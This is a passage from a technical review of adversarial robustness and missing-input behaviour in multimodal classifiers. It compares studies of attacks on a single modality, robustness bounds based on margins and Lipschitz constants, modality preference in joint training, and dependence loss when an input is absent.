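| Cars | Camera image | 16/256 | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| Cars | Lidar depth | 16/256 | 93.5 | 1.6 | 93.2 |
| Cars | Stereo depth | 16/256 | 93.5 | 3.6 | 92.8 |
| Sentiment | Sound | 0.8 | 79.8 | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| Sentiment | Video | 8/256 | 79.8 | 51.2 | 73.4 |
| Sentiment | Text | One word | 79.8 | 39.5 | 69.8 |

The results for cars are the clearest evidence that redundant inputs do not by themselves protect a model. A detector trained without lidar scored 93.2, almost the same as the detector with all three inputs, so the camera image and stereo map contained nearly everything needed to find the cars. Yet when the attack altered the lidar map, the score of the detector with all three inputs fell to 1.6.

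Accuracy on sentiment fell less, partly because random guessing between the two possible answers is right half the time. Replacing one word still reduced the model's accuracy to below 50 per cent. With seven degrees of sentiment to choose from, the same kind of attack reduced its accuracy from 49.7 to 10.0 per cent, below the 14.3 per cent expected from random guessing.

Yang, Lin and colleagues also trained a separate model for each input and averaged the outputs, but this did not help either. Accuracy on kitchen actions was still 0.0 per cent whichever input they attacked, and the score for cars was between 3.1 and 12.6. In an average, unlike a majority vote, a single very large score can outweigh two moderate ones.

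On kitchen actions and object detection, Yang, Lin and colleagues report that the multimodal models had no significant advantage over a unimodal model under the same attack.

These attacks used the whole model, but an attacker may need much less. Yang, Lin and colleagues also computed transfer attacks on a unimodal classifier that used the target's own encoder. These attacks reduced the target's accuracy on kitchen actions from 30.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent when applied to frames, 0.1 per cent when applied to motion and 0.4 per cent when applied to sound.

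A targeted attack, designed to make the model predict the verb and noun of a randomly chosen clip, was slightly less harmful. Accuracy fell to between 2.0 and 2.6 per cent, but the model still got the verb right in 16 to 19 per cent of clips.

Yang, Lin and colleagues also adapted Kim and Ghosh's remedy by training a similar fusion layer on attacked inputs instead of noisy ones. This raised accuracy on kitchen actions under attack from zero to between 6.6 and 12.0 per cent. But when the camera image was attacked, the model with this layer scored 4.0 for cars, lower than the undefended model's 14.3. A design that copes well with random noise can evidently remain weak against a deliberate attack.

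### Attacks on sound or vision

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, studied a classifier that names an event from only two inputs: six seconds of sound and one video frame. On MIT-MUSIC, a set of videos of people playing eleven kinds of instrument, the classifier was right 88.5 per cent of the time. A model given only the frame scored 81.7 per cent and one given only the sound scored 59.6 per cent, so combining the inputs helped when neither was attacked.

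The damage depended heavily on the attack method. In one comparison where only the sound was altered, a single large step along the gradient left accuracy at 50.0 per cent. Ten steps of PGD reduced it to 13.5 per cent, and a version that carries momentum from one step to the next reduced it to 6.7 per cent. A classifier that used only the frame would have been right 81.7 per cent of the time.

An attack on the sound can also change what a model does with the picture. Tian and Xu trained another model to mark the part of the frame that produces the sound. It uses features of the sound to weight the parts of the frame. When they altered only the sound, the model marked the wrong places in the unaltered frame.

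They then compared five ways of combining the features, using the single-step attack:

| Fusion method | Clean | Sound attacked | Frame attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join features end to end | 88.5 | 51.9 | 45.2 |
| Add features | 88.5 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Rescale each by the other, then join | 89.4 | 45.2 | 43.3 |
| Rescale each by the other, then add | 89.4 | 33.7 | 44.2 |
| Use sound to rescale and shift visual features | 83.7 | 28.8 | 39.4 |

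Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between sound and vision may make a model less robust when both are attacked. Their results for a single attacked input better fit an explanation based on whether the two inputs share weights. Adding features involves no more interaction than joining them, since in both cases the final linear layer adds a contribution from the sound to one from the frame. But joined features have separate weights, while added features share them. Both methods with separate weights did better under an attack on the sound, including the one in which the inputs rescale each other.

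This evidence is limited. The test set had only 104 videos, so each one accounts for almost one percentage point. The first four methods differ by at most two videos when the frame is attacked. The single-step attack was also the weakest of the three.

### A medical study that found more resilience

Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* that multimodal models resist attacks better than unimodal ones. Their classifiers label chest X-rays as normal or abnormal using a front view, a side view and written notes. They used 3,999 cases from Indiana University.

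The study compares three models. The early-fusion model joins learned features from the images and text, which most papers would call mid fusion. The late-fusion model has separate image and text classifiers and a final layer trained on their outputs. The ensemble just adds the outputs together. The table gives F1 scores under attack, with a single-input classifier for comparison. The first two attacks use PGD with budgets of 0.03 and 0.2.

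| Attack | Joined features | Late fusion | Ensemble | Attacked input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 | – |
| Images, 0.03 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Images, 0.2 | 18.7 | 83.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Text, synonyms | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 | 37.3 |
| Text, half the words deleted | 79.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 81.1 |

Two of the three models withstood the smaller image attack very well, but the ensemble did not. All three took the same kinds of input, so the number of inputs cannot explain the difference.

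The text input probably explains much of the resilience. It includes the findings and impression from the radiologist's report, where sentences such as "No acute pulmonary disease" come close to stating the correct label. A classifier can therefore do well while relying little on the X-rays. Mozhegova and colleagues note that the image model performed poorly alone and that the combined model benefited from the strong language model.

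The late-fusion model seems to have learned to give the images little weight, since it still scored above 92 on altered images that reduced the ensemble's score to 14.7. When the attack replaced words with synonyms, however, late fusion did slightly worse than the text classifier alone. The other two models outperformed the text classifier in that test, but none of the three outperformed it when half the words were missing.

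The synonym attack was also easy to spot. One altered report contained the phrase "The lungs are authorize", which a doctor would notice immediately. The models' low scores under this attack show how much they depend on the text, but not that an attacker could change it unnoticed.

The F1 scores also need careful interpretation because about 64 per cent of the cases are abnormal. If abnormal is the positive class, a model that always predicts "abnormal" has an F1 score of about 78, so the scores near 80 with half the words missing may reflect little ability to tell the cases apart. A score of 0.0 could likewise come from a model that labels every X-ray normal, which would be correct for more than a third of them.

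### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare the attacked classifier with different baselines. Mozhegova and colleagues use a unimodal model under the same attack, while Tian and Xu's main comparison uses a unimodal model that receives only the clean input. Tian and Xu also report the scores needed for the other comparison. The table shows the percentage of events identified correctly under the momentum attack, with a budget of 0.06 for either input. Kinetics-Sounds and AVE are two more video datasets, covering a wider range of events.

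| Dataset | Attacked input | Both inputs | Attacked input alone | Clean input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | Sound | 20.2 | 0.0 | 81.7 |
| MIT-MUSIC | Frame | 16.4 | 11.5 | 59.6 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Sound | 11.2 | 0.1 | 66.1 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Frame | 9.6 | 5.8 | 36.0 |
| AVE | Sound | 15.2 | 0.0 | 65.2 |
| AVE | Frame | 10.2 | 5.2 | 29.9 |

In every row, the multimodal classifier does better than a model given only the attacked input, and much worse than a model given only the clean one. The medical study uses the first comparison, by which fusion makes the classifier more robust. That comparison is relevant to someone deciding whether to add a second input to an existing system. The second comparison, by which fusion makes the classifier less robust, shows how much accuracy the system loses by continuing to use an altered input.

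The choice of comparison does not fully explain the different results, because Yang, Lin and colleagues found no significant advantage for multimodal models on two of their tasks, even over a unimodal model under the same attack. The size of the attack is not an obvious explanation either. Their budget for video frames was 8/256, or about 0.031, close to the medical study's smaller budget of 0.03. But the two budgets may not be equivalent, because the medical study rescales its pixel values, and a budget of 0.03 applied after rescaling would allow a smaller change to the original image.

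A more likely explanation is that the models differed in how much they relied on the attacked input. In the medical study, the text was enough to classify most cases, and the image attack did not change it. When the attack altered the text instead, late fusion fell from 93.7 to 33.0. Yang, Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in sentiment classification, where text was also the most informative input and replacing one word did the most damage. The two studies look much less contradictory when we compare attacks on the most informative input.

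But an input can be unnecessary for the task and still strongly influence a trained model. The car detector hardly needed its lidar map, yet attacking that map was enough to make it fail. Testing whether fusion protects a particular classifier therefore requires attacking each input in turn and comparing the result with both kinds of unimodal model. The medical study's results table omits the text classifier's score on unaltered reports, so readers cannot tell whether late fusion under an image attack did better than the text classifier alone.

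## Why can one attacked input outweigh the others?

In several of these experiments, the clean inputs held enough information for a correct answer, yet an attack on one other input made the classifier fail. Yang, Wei and colleagues explain mathematically how this can happen in a simple multimodal classifier with a separate encoder for each input and a linear classifier on top. There, a clean input adds a fixed amount to the correct label's lead, whatever happens to the other inputs, so the attacker only has to push the altered input's contribution far enough in the opposite direction.

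### Margins and weights

Take the barking-dog clip again, and suppose that the closest competitor to the correct label is "car horn". One encoder turns the frames x₁ into features φ₁, and another turns the sound x₂ into features φ₂. The linear classifier multiplies the features by weights, with a different set of weights for each label. Let v₁ be the frames' weights for "dog barking" minus their weights for "car horn", and v₂ the same difference for the sound. The correct label then leads by

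lead = v₁·φ₁ + v₂·φ₂ + β

where β is a constant that does not depend on the clip.

Yang, Wei and colleagues split each product in two. The integration factor c = ‖v‖ is the length of the weight vector. The uni-modal margin ζ = v·φ / ‖v‖ is the distance of the features from the boundary where that input favours neither label. It is positive if the input favours the correct label and negative if it favours the wrong one. This gives

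lead = c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β

An attacker cannot change a margin directly, only the frames or the sound. The Lipschitz constant τ limits how fast the margin can change with the input:

|ζ(x) − ζ(x′)| ≤ τ ‖x − x′‖₂

Here x′ is the altered input, and ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean norm.

### How large a change the attacker needs

To change the label, the attacker has to reduce the lead to zero. Suppose they alter only the first input, by a distance d₁. Its margin falls by at most τ₁d₁, so the lead falls by at most c₁τ₁d₁. The second input still contributes c₂ζ₂. The lead therefore cannot reach zero unless

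d₁ ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁)

For an attack on the second input, the numerator is the same and the denominator is c₂τ₂. Yang, Wei and colleagues call the product η = cτ an input's vulnerability indicator. It is large if the classifier gives the input a lot of weight, if the encoder reacts strongly to small changes in the input, or both.

If the attacker alters both inputs, the lead falls by at most η₁d₁ + η₂d₂, and the total size of the change is d = √(d₁² + d₂²). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

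d ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √(η₁² + η₂²)

For example, let c = (2, 1), ζ = (1.5, 1), τ = (3, 1) and β = 0. The lead is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4, and the vulnerability indicators are 6 and 1. The bound is 4/6, or about 0.67, if only the first input is attacked, 4 if only the second is, and 4/√37, or about 0.66, if both are. Altering the second input as well as the first hardly helps the attacker, because the first input's indicator is six times as large.

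The bound for the first input also shows how much protection the clean input gives:

ζ₁/τ₁ + (c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁) = 0.5 + 0.17

The first term is the bound for a model that used only the first input, with the same weights. The clean input raises it from 0.5 to 0.67. A third input that also contributed 1 to the lead would raise it to 0.83. Each clean input raises the bound, but only by its contribution to the lead divided by the attacked input's vulnerability indicator.

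All these figures are lower bounds. No change to the first input smaller than 0.67 can make "car horn" overtake "dog barking", but a change of 0.67 may well not be enough. The constant τ describes the steepest response anywhere in the region, and the encoder may respond much less around a particular clip. If the first margin could change at a rate of only 0.5 near this clip, instead of 3, the attacker would need a change of at least 4, the same as the bound for the second input. A smaller bound for one input therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that it is easier to attack.

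The bound compares the correct label with only one wrong label. The label with the second-highest score is not always the easiest to reach, so a full guarantee has to use the smallest bound over all wrong labels. The bound also depends on the input's units, so if the sound values were ten times larger, the bound for the sound would be ten times larger too. The value of c means little without τ, because halving a modality's features and doubling its classifier weights doubles c and halves τ without changing their product η or any prediction.

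### When the inputs disagree

A clean input can also make an attack easier. If ζ₂ in the example is −1 instead of 1, the second input favours the wrong label. The classifier is still right, but the lead drops to 2 and the bound for the first input drops to 0.33, below the 0.5 that input would have on its own.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, use this kind of disagreement to prove that, for at least one sample, an attack on one input can defeat a multimodal classifier while being no larger than the attack needed to defeat a unimodal classifier on that input. The proof considers two labels and a clip whose sound favours the correct label by s while its video favours the wrong one by t. If t is larger than s, the model is wrong before any attack. Otherwise, the attacker only has to reduce the sound's contribution to below t,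 whereas fooling a classifier that used only the sound would require reducing it to zero.

The theorem refutes the claim that a second input always makes a classifier more robust. It does not show how common the exceptions are, and when both inputs favour the correct label, the same arithmetic shows that the second input does make the classifier more robust. The proof also assumes that the multimodal classifier has the same weights as the two unimodal ones, but joint training may not produce those weights.

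In the paper's experiments on AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with 527 types of sound event, a model that combined sound and video features had a mean average precision of 0.427. Attacking the video reduced this to 0.339, and attacking the sound reduced it to 0.310. A sound-only model under attack scored 0.183, so the clean video did help. When both inputs were attacked, the multimodal model scored 0.182 and lost this advantage.

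### Why training favours one input

The imbalance between vulnerability indicators often arises in joint training, which tends to produce a modality preference, in which the model relies on one modality and learns less from the others. The formula itself does not require the indicators to be uneven.

One reason is that all the encoders learn from the same loss. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) traces the effect with the chain rule. The update to each encoder is a product of several factors, and one of them, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, is common to all encoders. With two labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of this factor is

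1 / (1 + e^lead)

At the start of training, when the lead is about 0, the factor is 0.5. If the model then learns to classify a clip from its sound alone and reaches a lead of 4, the factor falls to 0.018. The frame encoder then gets a signal about 28 times weaker than at the start, even if it still has much to learn.

*On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) calls the result "modality laziness" and illustrates it with two inputs that carry three useful features each. Two classifiers, each trained on one input, learn all six features between them, but a classifier trained jointly on both inputs learns only three, because those are enough to bring the training loss to zero. The other three might have helped on new data, or when an attacker altered the first three.

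Researchers give different accounts of which input a network comes to rely on most. According to the "greedy learner hypothesis" in *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022), it is the modality that the network can learn from fastest. *Modality Competition* (2022) gives a theoretical analysis in which chance also matters. Each encoder starts with random weights, and the network learns the modalities that happen to correlate best with those weights but fails to explore the rest.

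Under either account, the dominant input need not be the most useful one. In a toy task in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), the model learned one modality first even though learning the other reduced the loss more. *MOSAIC* (2026) notes that a jointly trained network can even do worse than its best unimodal counterpart.

The preference may also outlast the early stage of training. In linear networks, the model uses only one modality for longer when fusion happens in a deeper layer. If the network has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data, the preference can become permanent.

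### From preference to vulnerability

Yang, Wei and colleagues argue that modality preference weakens a classifier in two ways. The neglected input gets a small margin, so it adds little to the lead. The preferred input gets a large integration factor, which magnifies any change to its margin. If the preferred input's encoder is also sensitive, that input's vulnerability indicator becomes much larger than the other's.

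In the worked example, suppose better training had increased the second margin from 1 to 1.5 and swapped the integration factors to (1, 2). The lead would be 4.5, and the vulnerability indicators would be 3 and 2. The bound for the first input would rise from 0.67 to 1.5, and the bound for a joint attack from 0.66 to 1.25. The bound for the second input would fall from 4 to 2.25, but an attacker who could choose which input to attack would still have a harder task.

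Their evidence comes from Kinetics-Sounds, where a jointly trained model relied more on sound than on visual input. The sound features separated the classes more clearly, the estimated vulnerability indicators were higher for sound, and attacks on sound did far more damage. They also used the bound to design a training method that made the indicators more even.

But Li, Qu and colleagues found the reverse on the same dataset. Their model identified 86.5 per cent of events on clean data, 85.6 per cent when the attack altered the sound, and only 6.6 per cent when it altered the video. Tian and Xu's classifier, also tested on this dataset, failed under either attack. The models and budgets differed. Li, Qu and colleagues used a network designed for video, while Yang, Wei and colleagues took three frames from each clip. The dominant input evidently depends on the model as well as the data, so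 an input that is weak in one model may not be weak in another.

The theory also does not require the preferred input to be the weakest. An input with a large c and a very small τ could dominate the decision and still be hard to attack. Telling these cases apart requires estimating τ, which Yang, Wei and colleagues describe as computationally demanding. Preference is also hard to measure. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) points out that most methods detect imbalance from signals that the dominant modality distorts, such as gradient ratios or the model's own predictions.

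### Late fusion

Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, extend the argument to late fusion with a weighted average of the separate classifiers' scores. They define the margin ξ as the score that one of these classifiers gives the correct label minus the score it gives the competitor. With fusion weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the bound for a change to both inputs is

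(w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂) / √((w₁τ₁)² + (w₂τ₂)²)

The fusion weights take the place of the integration factors, and τ now limits how fast ξ can change. The result doesn't require a linear classifier on joined features, because the separate classifiers can be any networks with a finite τ. It also fits the weak results of averaging on kitchen actions and cars, since the formula allows one altered input to produce a very large score.

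Gong and colleagues conclude that larger margins make the system more robust, which is true if τ stays the same. But multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten increases both its margin and its τ tenfold, so the ratio of margin to τ doesn't change. A training method that increases margins therefore also has to control the classifiers' sensitivity.

A more serious limit is that the proof uses the same weights before and after the attack, whereas dynamic fusion chooses new weights for each sample. A fusion rule that gives more weight to confident classifiers is meant to favour reliable inputs, but it can also give an attacker extra influence. Suppose both margins are 2 and an attack reduces the first to −1. With equal weights the lead is still 0.5, so the label stays correct. But if the attack also makes the first classifier very confident, the weights might shift to 0.8 and 0.2. The lead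 is then −0.4 and the label is wrong.

Gong and colleagues tested both static and dynamic fusion, but with random noise. On MVSA, a set of social media posts with images and text, their training method raised the accuracy of static fusion under heavy noise from 55.2 to 63.0 per cent, but that of a dynamic method called PDF only from 63.1 to 63.8 per cent. They suggest the second gain was smaller because dynamic fusion gives less weight to the weaker input, whose margin the training had improved. These results support the idea that margins matter, but do not test the bound against a worst-case change.

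### Is fusion itself the weak point?

In the formulas so far, η is the product of a factor from the encoder and a factor from the fusion step, so both contribute. Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, argue instead that fusion is the key vulnerability. Their framework, MUROAN, looks for parts of the image or text whose removal changes the fused features, then searches for a small set of removals that changes the answer. They call this a decoupling attack because it is meant to break the link between the inputs.

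They tested one model that answers questions about images and two that identify hateful memes. For comparison, they used an established image attack that makes small changes to nearly every pixel.

| Model | How it combines features | Success of MUROAN | Input changed | Success of image attack | Input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, questions | Multiplication | 100% | 1.16% | 79.77% | 93.99% |
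| Late Fusion, memes | Addition | 97.25% | 16.93% | 59.11% | 99.86% |
| MMBT, memes | Self-attention | 83.33% | 5.73% | 47.19% | 94.92% |

Removing parts of the image was enough for some samples, changing the text was enough for others, and some required changes to both. An established attack on the text alone succeeded on 49.3 per cent of Pythia's questions but on none of the memes.

These results show that a small part of the input can decide the answer, but they don't show that fusion is the cause. Removing the most important pixels would also harm an image-only classifier. The amounts changed by each attack are also hard to compare directly, because MUROAN minimises the number of changed points, while the image attack keeps each change small. And if the missing pixels showed the object a question was about, a different answer may be reasonable. Attacks applied directly to the encoders'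 outputs, like those that defeated the gating defence on kitchen actions, provide stronger evidence about fusion.

*SoundBreak* (2026), a more recent study, points to the encoder. It tests attacks on the sound alone in models that take sound, video and text. On questions about videos from the AVQA dataset, an attack that shifted the audio encoder's output succeeded 89.12 per cent of the time, while an attack aimed at the model's final output succeeded only 10.27 per cent of the time. The first attack shows that harmful changes to the sound exist, so the second attack's low success rate reflects a failure to find them. Small shifts in the audio encoder's output also seem to have been enough to disrupt everything after it. The altered sounds rarely worked on other models, which again suggests a weakness specific to the encoder.

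### Models that mix their inputs earlier

The original bound assumes that each margin depends on only one input. This assumption fails if the encoders exchange information, as they do with cross-attention, in which tokens from one modality draw on tokens from another. An attack on the sound can then change the features of video frames that were not attacked. Tian and Xu observed something similar when altered sound made a model mark the wrong part of the picture.

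Yang, Wei and colleagues extend the bound by adding cross terms. Let τ₂₁ limit how fast the second margin can change when the attacker alters the first input. The vulnerability indicator of the first input becomes

η₁ = c₁τ₁₁ + c₂τ₂₁

In the worked example, a τ₂₁ of 2 would raise this indicator from 6 to 8 and lower the bound for the first input from 0.67 to 0.5. The clean input's contribution is no longer fixed, because the attack can reduce it.

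This formula requires the values of τ to be finite, and for attention they may not be. Suppose, for simplicity, that tokens are single numbers, and a sound token attends to two frame tokens, R and −R. Attention compares tokens by multiplying them. If the sound token is 0, both frame tokens get equal weight and the output is 0. If an attacker raises the sound token to 0.01, the output becomes about 1 when R is 10, and about 76 when R is 100. The same small change to the sound has a much larger effect when the frame tokens are large, even though the attacker did not change the frames.

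*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that no single constant holds for all possible inputs to standard dot-product self-attention. Models that put frame and sound tokens into one sequence use this operation. A constant does exist within a limited range of inputs, but the known bounds grow with sequence length and input size, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). For cross-attention, *PA-RNet* (2025) derives a finite constant when one input stays fixed and the values are bounded. Since pixels and sound samples have a limited range, the extended bound can still apply to real models, but τ may be so large that the bound covers only negligible changes.

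The evidence that models with attention are unevenly vulnerable therefore comes mainly from experiments. When Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked a transformer on VGGSound, its accuracy was 22.8 per cent when they altered the sound and 43.1 per cent when they altered the frames. They said the exchange between its tokens went beyond their assumption. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) cites reports of models with many kinds of fusion relying on only some of their inputs. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of imbalance in models that combine language with images, several of which favour text.

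*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025), which introduces VARMAT, uses the size of each modality's loss gradient as a practical substitute for the vulnerability indicator τ. This gradient can be computed for any differentiable fusion step and measures the model's sensitivity at one particular example. It can identify the modality that is easiest to attack with a very small change, but unlike τ, it does not bound the effect of a larger change.

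## How much does a classifier lose when an input is missing?

A missing input lowers a classifier's score because the information it carried about the label is gone. The score may fall further if the classifier learned to depend on that input and now uses the remaining inputs less well than a model trained only on those inputs. Better training could in principle avoid this further loss, so it is worth measuring separately.

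### Information loss and dependence loss

Suppose a classifier learns from text and images, and the images are then missing. Let F be its score with both inputs and M its score with text alone. Let U be the score of a text-only model, trained and tested without images. The total loss is then

F − M = (F − U) + (U − M)

The term F − U is the information loss, or how much the images helped a model that could use them. The term U − M is the dependence loss. When this loss is positive, switching to the text-only model would be better whenever the images are missing.

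The information loss and the dependence loss are both inexact. F and U depend both on the data and on how well each model was trained, so a badly trained multimodal network can make the information loss negative. The dependence loss may also include the effect of an unfamiliar placeholder for the missing input.

Researchers often estimate what each modality contributes using only the samples that have every input, which can bias the estimate if those samples differ from the rest. When the label was the logical OR of two inputs, *ICYM2I* found that this overstated how much unique information one of the inputs carried. It corrects for this by weighting each complete sample by the inverse of the estimated probability that a sample like it is complete, so that the kinds of sample that often lack an input count for more.

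### A transformer without most of its text

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*. They trained ViLT, a transformer that processes words and image patches in one sequence, on complete pairs of text and images, then removed the text from most of the test samples.

The three tasks were naming a film's genres from its poster and plot description (MM-IMDb, scored by F1 averaged over genres), naming a dish from a photograph and text (UPMC Food-101, scored by accuracy), and recognising hateful memes (Hateful Memes, scored by AUROC). AUROC is the probability, in percent, that the model ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 50.

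| Dataset | All text present | 30% of texts present | 10% of texts present | Image-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb (F1) | 55.3 | 31.2 | 23.1 | 35.0 |
| Food-101 (accuracy) | 91.9 | 65.9 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes (AUROC) | 70.2 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 56.3 |

On MM-IMDb and Food-101, ViLT with 30 per cent of the texts did worse than a model that had no text at all. The true dependence loss is larger than this comparison suggests, because ViLT still had complete inputs for 30 per cent of the samples. Accuracy is an average over samples, so the loss on Food-101 can be worked out. If ViLT was right on 91.9 per cent of the complete samples, its accuracy a on the others satisfies

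0.3 × 91.9 + 0.7 × a = 65.9

which gives 54.8 per cent. The same calculation with 10 per cent of the texts gives 54.7. Removing the text from a Food-101 sample therefore cost about 37 points, of which about 20 were information loss and 17 were dependence loss.

ViLT stayed above the image-only model on Hateful Memes, but there too some of the test samples still had text. When Ma and colleagues removed the text from every sample, ViLT scored 54.9, slightly below the image-only model's 56.3. When they removed all the images instead, it scored 55.7, compared with 58.3 for a text-only model. The dependence loss is small, but it could not have been much larger, because Hateful Memes includes examples added to defeat models that rely on one input, and all four scores are close to chance.

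For MM-IMDb, the paper gives a score of 35.0 with no text. This would mean that ViLT did better without text than with a tenth of the texts, when it scored 23.1. The 35.0 is identical to the image-only model's score and probably belongs to that model.

Ma and colleagues also compared fusion at the first layer (early) with fusion at the last (late), and concluded that the best choice depends on the dataset. With 30 per cent of the texts, late fusion scored higher on Food-101 (69.1 against 65.9) and early fusion scored higher on Hateful Memes (60.2 against 57.8). On MM-IMDb, early fusion was only 0.2 points better, and an automatic search with 10 per cent of the texts selected late fusion.

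However, the result for Hateful Memes is weak evidence about robustness. Early fusion scored higher when texts were missing because it already led by 5.7 points on complete data. It lost 10.0 points when texts were missing, compared with 6.7 for late fusion.

### Twenty-seven comparisons with a text-only model

Sui and colleagues measured the scores F, U and M for nine architectures on three datasets. Six architectures combine a basic or stronger pair of text and image encoders through concatenation, a learned gate or cross-attention. Two are based on CLIP, which encodes text and images separately, and one is BLIP-2, a vision-language model. The datasets are Hateful Memes; IU-XRay, which pairs chest X-rays with radiology reports; and SNLI-VE, where the model decides whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence.

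Each multimodal model was trained on complete image-text pairs, then tested with and without the images. The text-only models had the same architecture but received an empty image input in both training and testing. In all 27 settings, the text-only model beat the multimodal model tested without images. The multimodal model with both inputs scored highest in 26 settings and tied with the text-only model in the other.

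The total loss averaged 4.74 F1 points and ranged from 0.08 to 20.29. The scores for each setting split this average into 1.43 points of information loss and 3.31 points of dependence loss. The dependence loss, about 70 per cent of the total, was avoidable in principle.

Dependence loss was very uneven across the settings in this average. The median was only 1.38 points, and four of the 27 settings account for half of the total. In five settings, all on Hateful Memes, the loss was smaller than the standard deviation of the missing-image score over three training runs. The consistent direction is good evidence that dependence loss is common, but it was slight in many of these models.

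Sui and colleagues observe that architectures with more interaction between text and images, such as cross-attention, tend to lose more. With the basic encoders, cross-attention lost 12.0 points on average, concatenation 6.5 and gating 5.8. With the stronger encoders, the average losses were nearly equal, at 2.8, 2.7 and 2.5 points respectively. The pattern may depend as much on the encoders as on the fusion step.

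They also tested the basic cross-attention model without text. The table splits the loss in both directions.

| Dataset | Missing input | Both inputs (F) | Unimodal model (U) | Input missing (M) | Information loss | Dependence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | Image | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 | 0.41 | 10.78 |
| Hateful Memes | Text | 68.82 | 66.58 | 63.32 | 2.24 | 3.26 |
| IU-XRay | Image | 84.57 | 80.97 | 80.00 | 3.60 | 0.97 |
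| IU-XRay | Text | 84.57 | 75.32 | 73.58 | 9.25 | 1.74 |
| SNLI-VE | Image | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| SNLI-VE | Text | 86.64 | 68.74 | 64.48 | 17.90 | 4.26 |

On SNLI-VE, the model loses a little over 20 points whether the image or the text is missing, but mostly for different reasons. Three quarters of the loss without images is dependence loss, while four fifths of the loss without text is information loss. Better training could therefore recover much of the loss without images but little of the loss without text.

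The SNLI-VE figures also reflect a flaw in the dataset. The task is to judge whether a picture supports a sentence, but the text-only model scored 81.85 without the picture because the wording of the sentences often reveals the label. A multimodal model can use the picture and so rely less on these cues, which may be why it did so much worse when the picture was missing. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and a similar one with the text in the Hateful Memes images. They report the same ordering on datasets without these flaws.

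The image-only model on SNLI-VE may not have learned anything. It scored 68.74 with a standard deviation of 0.00 over three runs, and a model that always answered positive would get the same score if 52.4 per cent of the pairs were positive. The dependence loss of 4.26 in that row would then compare the multimodal model with one that always gives the same answer.

Sui and colleagues also tested models on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. One of the models with stronger encoders answered 50.8 per cent of the questions correctly with both inputs and 38.9 per cent without the pictures, while a text-only model answered 47.2 per cent. When the multimodal model was given the wrong picture for each question, it scored 39.9 per cent, about the same as with no picture.

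### Frozen encoders and vision-language models

Joint training can leave an encoder undertrained, as in the accounts of modality preference, but the step that combines the modalities can evidently cause dependence loss by itself. In *Lluna*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined separately trained unimodal models, kept their weights fixed, and trained only the combining step on the task. Across tasks in emotion, scene understanding and medicine, the combination's advantage over a surviving unimodal model shrank as other inputs disappeared, and sometimes became a disadvantage, even though the surviving model's own input had not changed.

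Large vision-language models accept text without an image, so a missing image is less unusual for them, but they still lose accuracy. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) tested LLaVA on 2,017 science questions that come with pictures. As more pictures were removed, the model's accuracy fell from 54.5 to 48.6 per cent. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.31 to 0.38. Its confidence did not fall in line with its accuracy, so a system that flags unreliable answers by their low confidence would miss many of them. The experiment has no text-only model for comparison, so it cannot separate the two losses.

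Accuracy may also understate how much a missing input matters. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) restored missing inputs to vision-language models on four tasks, including MM-IMDb. In the task with the largest effect, the median model changed its answer on 70.1 per cent of the samples. This figure does not measure lost accuracy, because a changed answer is not always a corrected one. Models rarely predicted these changes when asked to.

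### Do rotated weights explain the loss?

Sui and colleagues looked for signs of dependence in the weights. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix, which responds more strongly to features that point in certain directions. The k strongest input directions span a subspace, which is roughly the part of the features that the layer uses most. If training with images changed what a layer uses, this subspace should have rotated relative to that of the same layer in the text-only model.

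Principal angles measure such a rotation. To find the first, take one direction from each subspace so that the two are as close together as possible, and measure the angle between them. Then do the same among the directions at right angles to those already chosen, until there are k angles. For two pages of an open book, the first angle is 0 degrees because both pages contain the line of the spine, and the second depends on how far the book is open. If V and V′ hold the strongest directions of the two layers, as perpendicular columns of length 1, then

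cos θᵢ = σᵢ(VᵀV′)

where σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value of the product. Identical subspaces give angles of 0, and subspaces at right angles to each other give angles of 90 degrees.

In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, the average angle was 16.0 degrees in one of the layers where text and images interact, but only 1.9 degrees in the final classifier. Sui and colleagues compared the average angle in these interaction layers with the total loss F − M across all 27 settings. The correlation was 0.91 after they put the model families on a common scale, and between 0.86 and 0.93 within the three families that had enough settings to calculate it.

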